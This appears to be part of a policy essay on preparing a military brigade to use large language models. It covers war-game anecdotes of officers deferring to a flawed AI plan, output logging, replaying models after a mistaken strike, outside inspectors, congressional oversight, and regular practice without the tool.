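Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, recommend that planners "break" models in training before using them in operations. They watched a war game at the Army War College in July 2025 in which one team was allowed to consult the AI system Donovan. Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but did not account for resource limits. Half an hour into play, the team realised the plan was flawed, but one member still said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

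Wilcox and Metcalf also advise people to think about a problem before they ask the software. That was not enough in this case. The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, but the first machine-made plan still took hold.

In another exercise that month, students wrote American policy for a crisis with China and never mentioned Taiwan. Donovan didn't mention it either, because it wasn't in the scenario or the students' papers. A facilitator noticed the omission. People usually look for false statements, so omissions are easy to miss. This suggests that the brigade's instructor should delete real details, such as the playground, from some summaries as well as adding false ones, such as a tank, to others.

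Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The software also ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a current one might well have kept track of the resource limits. These games are better evidence of how officers react to a confident plan than of what LLMs can do.

Wilcox and Pfaff use the same experience to argue for experiments in military education generally. Armies first made tanks move at the walking pace of infantry, and enthusiasts later claimed that tanks would make infantry almost obsolete. Armies needed years of trials to learn what tanks were good for. War colleges can run such trials with LLMs because their students are experienced officers and a failed plan kills nobody. The colleges can then tell the Pentagon what to demand from suppliers. The case is strong, though a classroom can't reproduce the fear and exhaustion of war. The experiments Hay wants at combat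 training centres would come closer, and they could also test whether confidence scores, ranked lists or colour codes make soldiers defer more to the model.

### What the log preserves

Once the brigade is using the LLM, Solomon would have officials store each output for at least five years, with a time stamp and the supervisor's name. In crisis planning, a lieutenant colonel or higher-ranking officer would approve the output, and the log would also include the request and a brief justification.

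For target files, the log should also show the model's version, what the model and the reviewer each read, and what the reviewer changed. An investigator can then tell whether the LLM left out a fact that was in the file, the file was wrong, or the reviewer ignored a correct summary. Each failure calls for a different remedy, and a log of approvals alone would look the same in all three cases.

A log records what reviewers clicked, but not whether they thought about the decision. Reviewers who have to justify 30 decisions a day will soon paste the same sentence into all of them. Solomon's proposal for one central log of all LLM-generated military content would also create a very attractive target for spies, since it would show what an army was looking at and what it planned to do. Keeping the logs in separate, secured stores would reduce the damage from a theft but slow down an inquiry. Solomon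 would also make the human approver legally and ethically responsible for the outcome, which encourages care but gives that person a motive to record little. An officer may even prefer to have no record at all.

### When a strike goes wrong

Suppose the brigade hits a house that its summary described as a command post. Investigators should first preserve the log unchanged and obtain a copy of the exact model version, because the supplier may soon retire it. They then give the model the same file and request again.

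One replay proves little, because an LLM's answers vary between runs. If the model makes this mistake in 5 per cent of runs, investigators would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing it in ten replays, and would need 59 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They should examine near misses in the same way, such as when a reviewer catches a false claim, because these reveal errors without anyone dying.

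The best precedent dates from 2003, before LLMs, when American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries worked largely automatically. Kane and Chaudhry recount that a Defense Science Board task force later found the problem was that crews could not challenge the sensor data once conditions no longer matched what the system assumed. The inquiry was useful to other units because it examined the relationship between the crew and the machine, not only who pressed the button.

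An inquiry can fail because nobody publishes it, as has happened so far with Minab. Kane and Chaudhry fear that a future war will bring a strike on a misidentified building, with no evaluation record to show whether anyone could have foreseen the error. The brigade's acceptance test would supply part of that record. The brigade could show that it had reason to trust the tool if the tool had made no mistakes on 299 files from towns, and investigators would know where to look next if the brigade had never tested such files.

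### Inspectors and legislators

Someone outside the brigade should also check its log. An inspector could arrive without warning, pick 50 approved files at random and have other analysts review them again. Solomon proposes a Military AI Oversight Committee that could make surprise inspections, suspend systems, investigate incidents and publish reports. It would also commission simulated crises and suspend any LLM that failed an escalation test.

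Solomon calls the committee independent but places it under the Department of Defense. Hegseth's cuts to the operational testing office, which he allowed only seven days to carry out, show how weak a body inside the department can be. Kane and Chaudhry would put part of the testing outside the Pentagon and require reports on the results.

Legislators can pass laws to create such bodies, but the executive may not set them up. In the United States, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 provided for a protected environment for testing, a team to evaluate AI and a committee to assign responsibility for overseeing it. By August 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had set up none of the three, although every deadline had passed. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, in War on the Rocks, describes a wider pattern of the administration denying that Congress can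 limit its power or refusing outright to follow Congress's directions. Congress can't legally enforce such requirements against a president who ignores them, but it can withhold money, investigate and, in the extreme, impeach.

The next defence bill might add more. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had put in a provision to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. But in July Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version in protest at the Iran war, and in mid-November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described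 its future as uncertain.

The incoming Democratic majorities have promised to examine the Pentagon's contracts, but they may find it hard to question suppliers. According to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and to work with the White House on them. A committee that asks a company for its test results should therefore expect the White House to be involved before the company answers.

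### Working without the tool

Finally, the brigade switches off the LLM for one day a month without notice, and the staff work from the full files. Hay compares this to soldiers practising with map and compass in case they lose GPS. He wants units to train for situations in which AI is unavailable, wrong or manipulated by an enemy. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), which strongly favours adoption, supports part of this approach. It calls for the military to put AI agents into war games and test whether a staff that relies on them can withstand attacks on its networks and radio links.

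Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) give a further reason in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. Drawing on Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist of war, they argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and keep it through experience, and that deference to AI erodes it. Their argument is theoretical, but the monthly exercise could help test it if the brigade had recorded its staff's speed and accuracy before it started using the LLM.

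A unit can easily turn the day into a formality by choosing a quiet one or postponing it during operations. The exercise also becomes impossible if the ministry has already cut the staff below the number needed to do the work by hand. The brigade would then discover, without much harm, that it no longer has a choice about using the software.

### Preparation as restraint, and as an invitation

Several of these measures also count as restraint, because they can keep an LLM out of a task or stop its use.

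| Measure | What it can stop |
|---|---|
| Closed functions | Named tasks, however good the model |
| Contract terms and tests | A version or setting that has not passed |
| Minimum time and staff | Any file beyond the number people can check |
| Planted errors | Nothing, unless a low catch rate suspends use |
| Logs | Nothing by themselves |
| Incident inquiries | Further use, if investigators can suspend it |
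| Outside oversight | Any use, if inspectors can suspend it or legislators cut its funding |
| Practice without the tool | Nothing, but it keeps stopping possible |

Critics can object that preparing for military use of LLMs makes it look normal. In their view, once a brigade has a certificate, a training course and a budget line for its LLM, people stop asking whether it should handle target files at all, and its success with summaries becomes the argument for letting it rank targets. Wilcox and Metcalf, who favour using the technology with care, share some of this concern. They warn that armed forces separate violence from command when they build machine decision-making into the use of violence without attending to why they are doing it. The habit of using LLMs also spreads easily. For example, a note under Wilcox and Pfaff's article on using such tools responsibly discloses that Gemini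 wrote the abstract, through the Pentagon's own portal.

The reply is that unprepared use is worse. Hay recalls that the British army sent tanks to the Somme in 1916 without understanding how to use them, and most broke down, got stuck in the mud or advanced to little effect. American troops in Vietnam received M16 rifles with no cleaning kits and little training, and the rifles jammed in firefights. The analyst who based an intelligence report on a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship seems to have worked without most of the safeguards described here.

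These cases show that prepared use of LLMs is better than unprepared use, but not that using them is better than doing without, which is the comparison the critics have in mind. The relevant comparison depends on the task. Pentagon staff will keep summarising documents with LLMs whatever the critics say, so the reply to the critics is convincing for that work. The brigade can still choose not to summarise target files with LLMs, so the critics' objection is strong there.

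Preparing to use LLMs can also lead people to reject them. After their trials with Donovan, Wilcox and Pfaff concluded that generative AI in its current form was "ill-suited for enhancing senior leader cognition at the strategic level". Officers who had only watched a supplier's demonstration would have had less reason to reach that conclusion. But a test restrains use only if failing it has consequences. The brigade's commander should write down beforehand which result would rule out using the LLM, and approval should lapse after, say, six months unless the commander renews it. Without an end date, anyone who wanted to stop using the LLM would have to persuade a staff that had already reorganised its work around the summaries.
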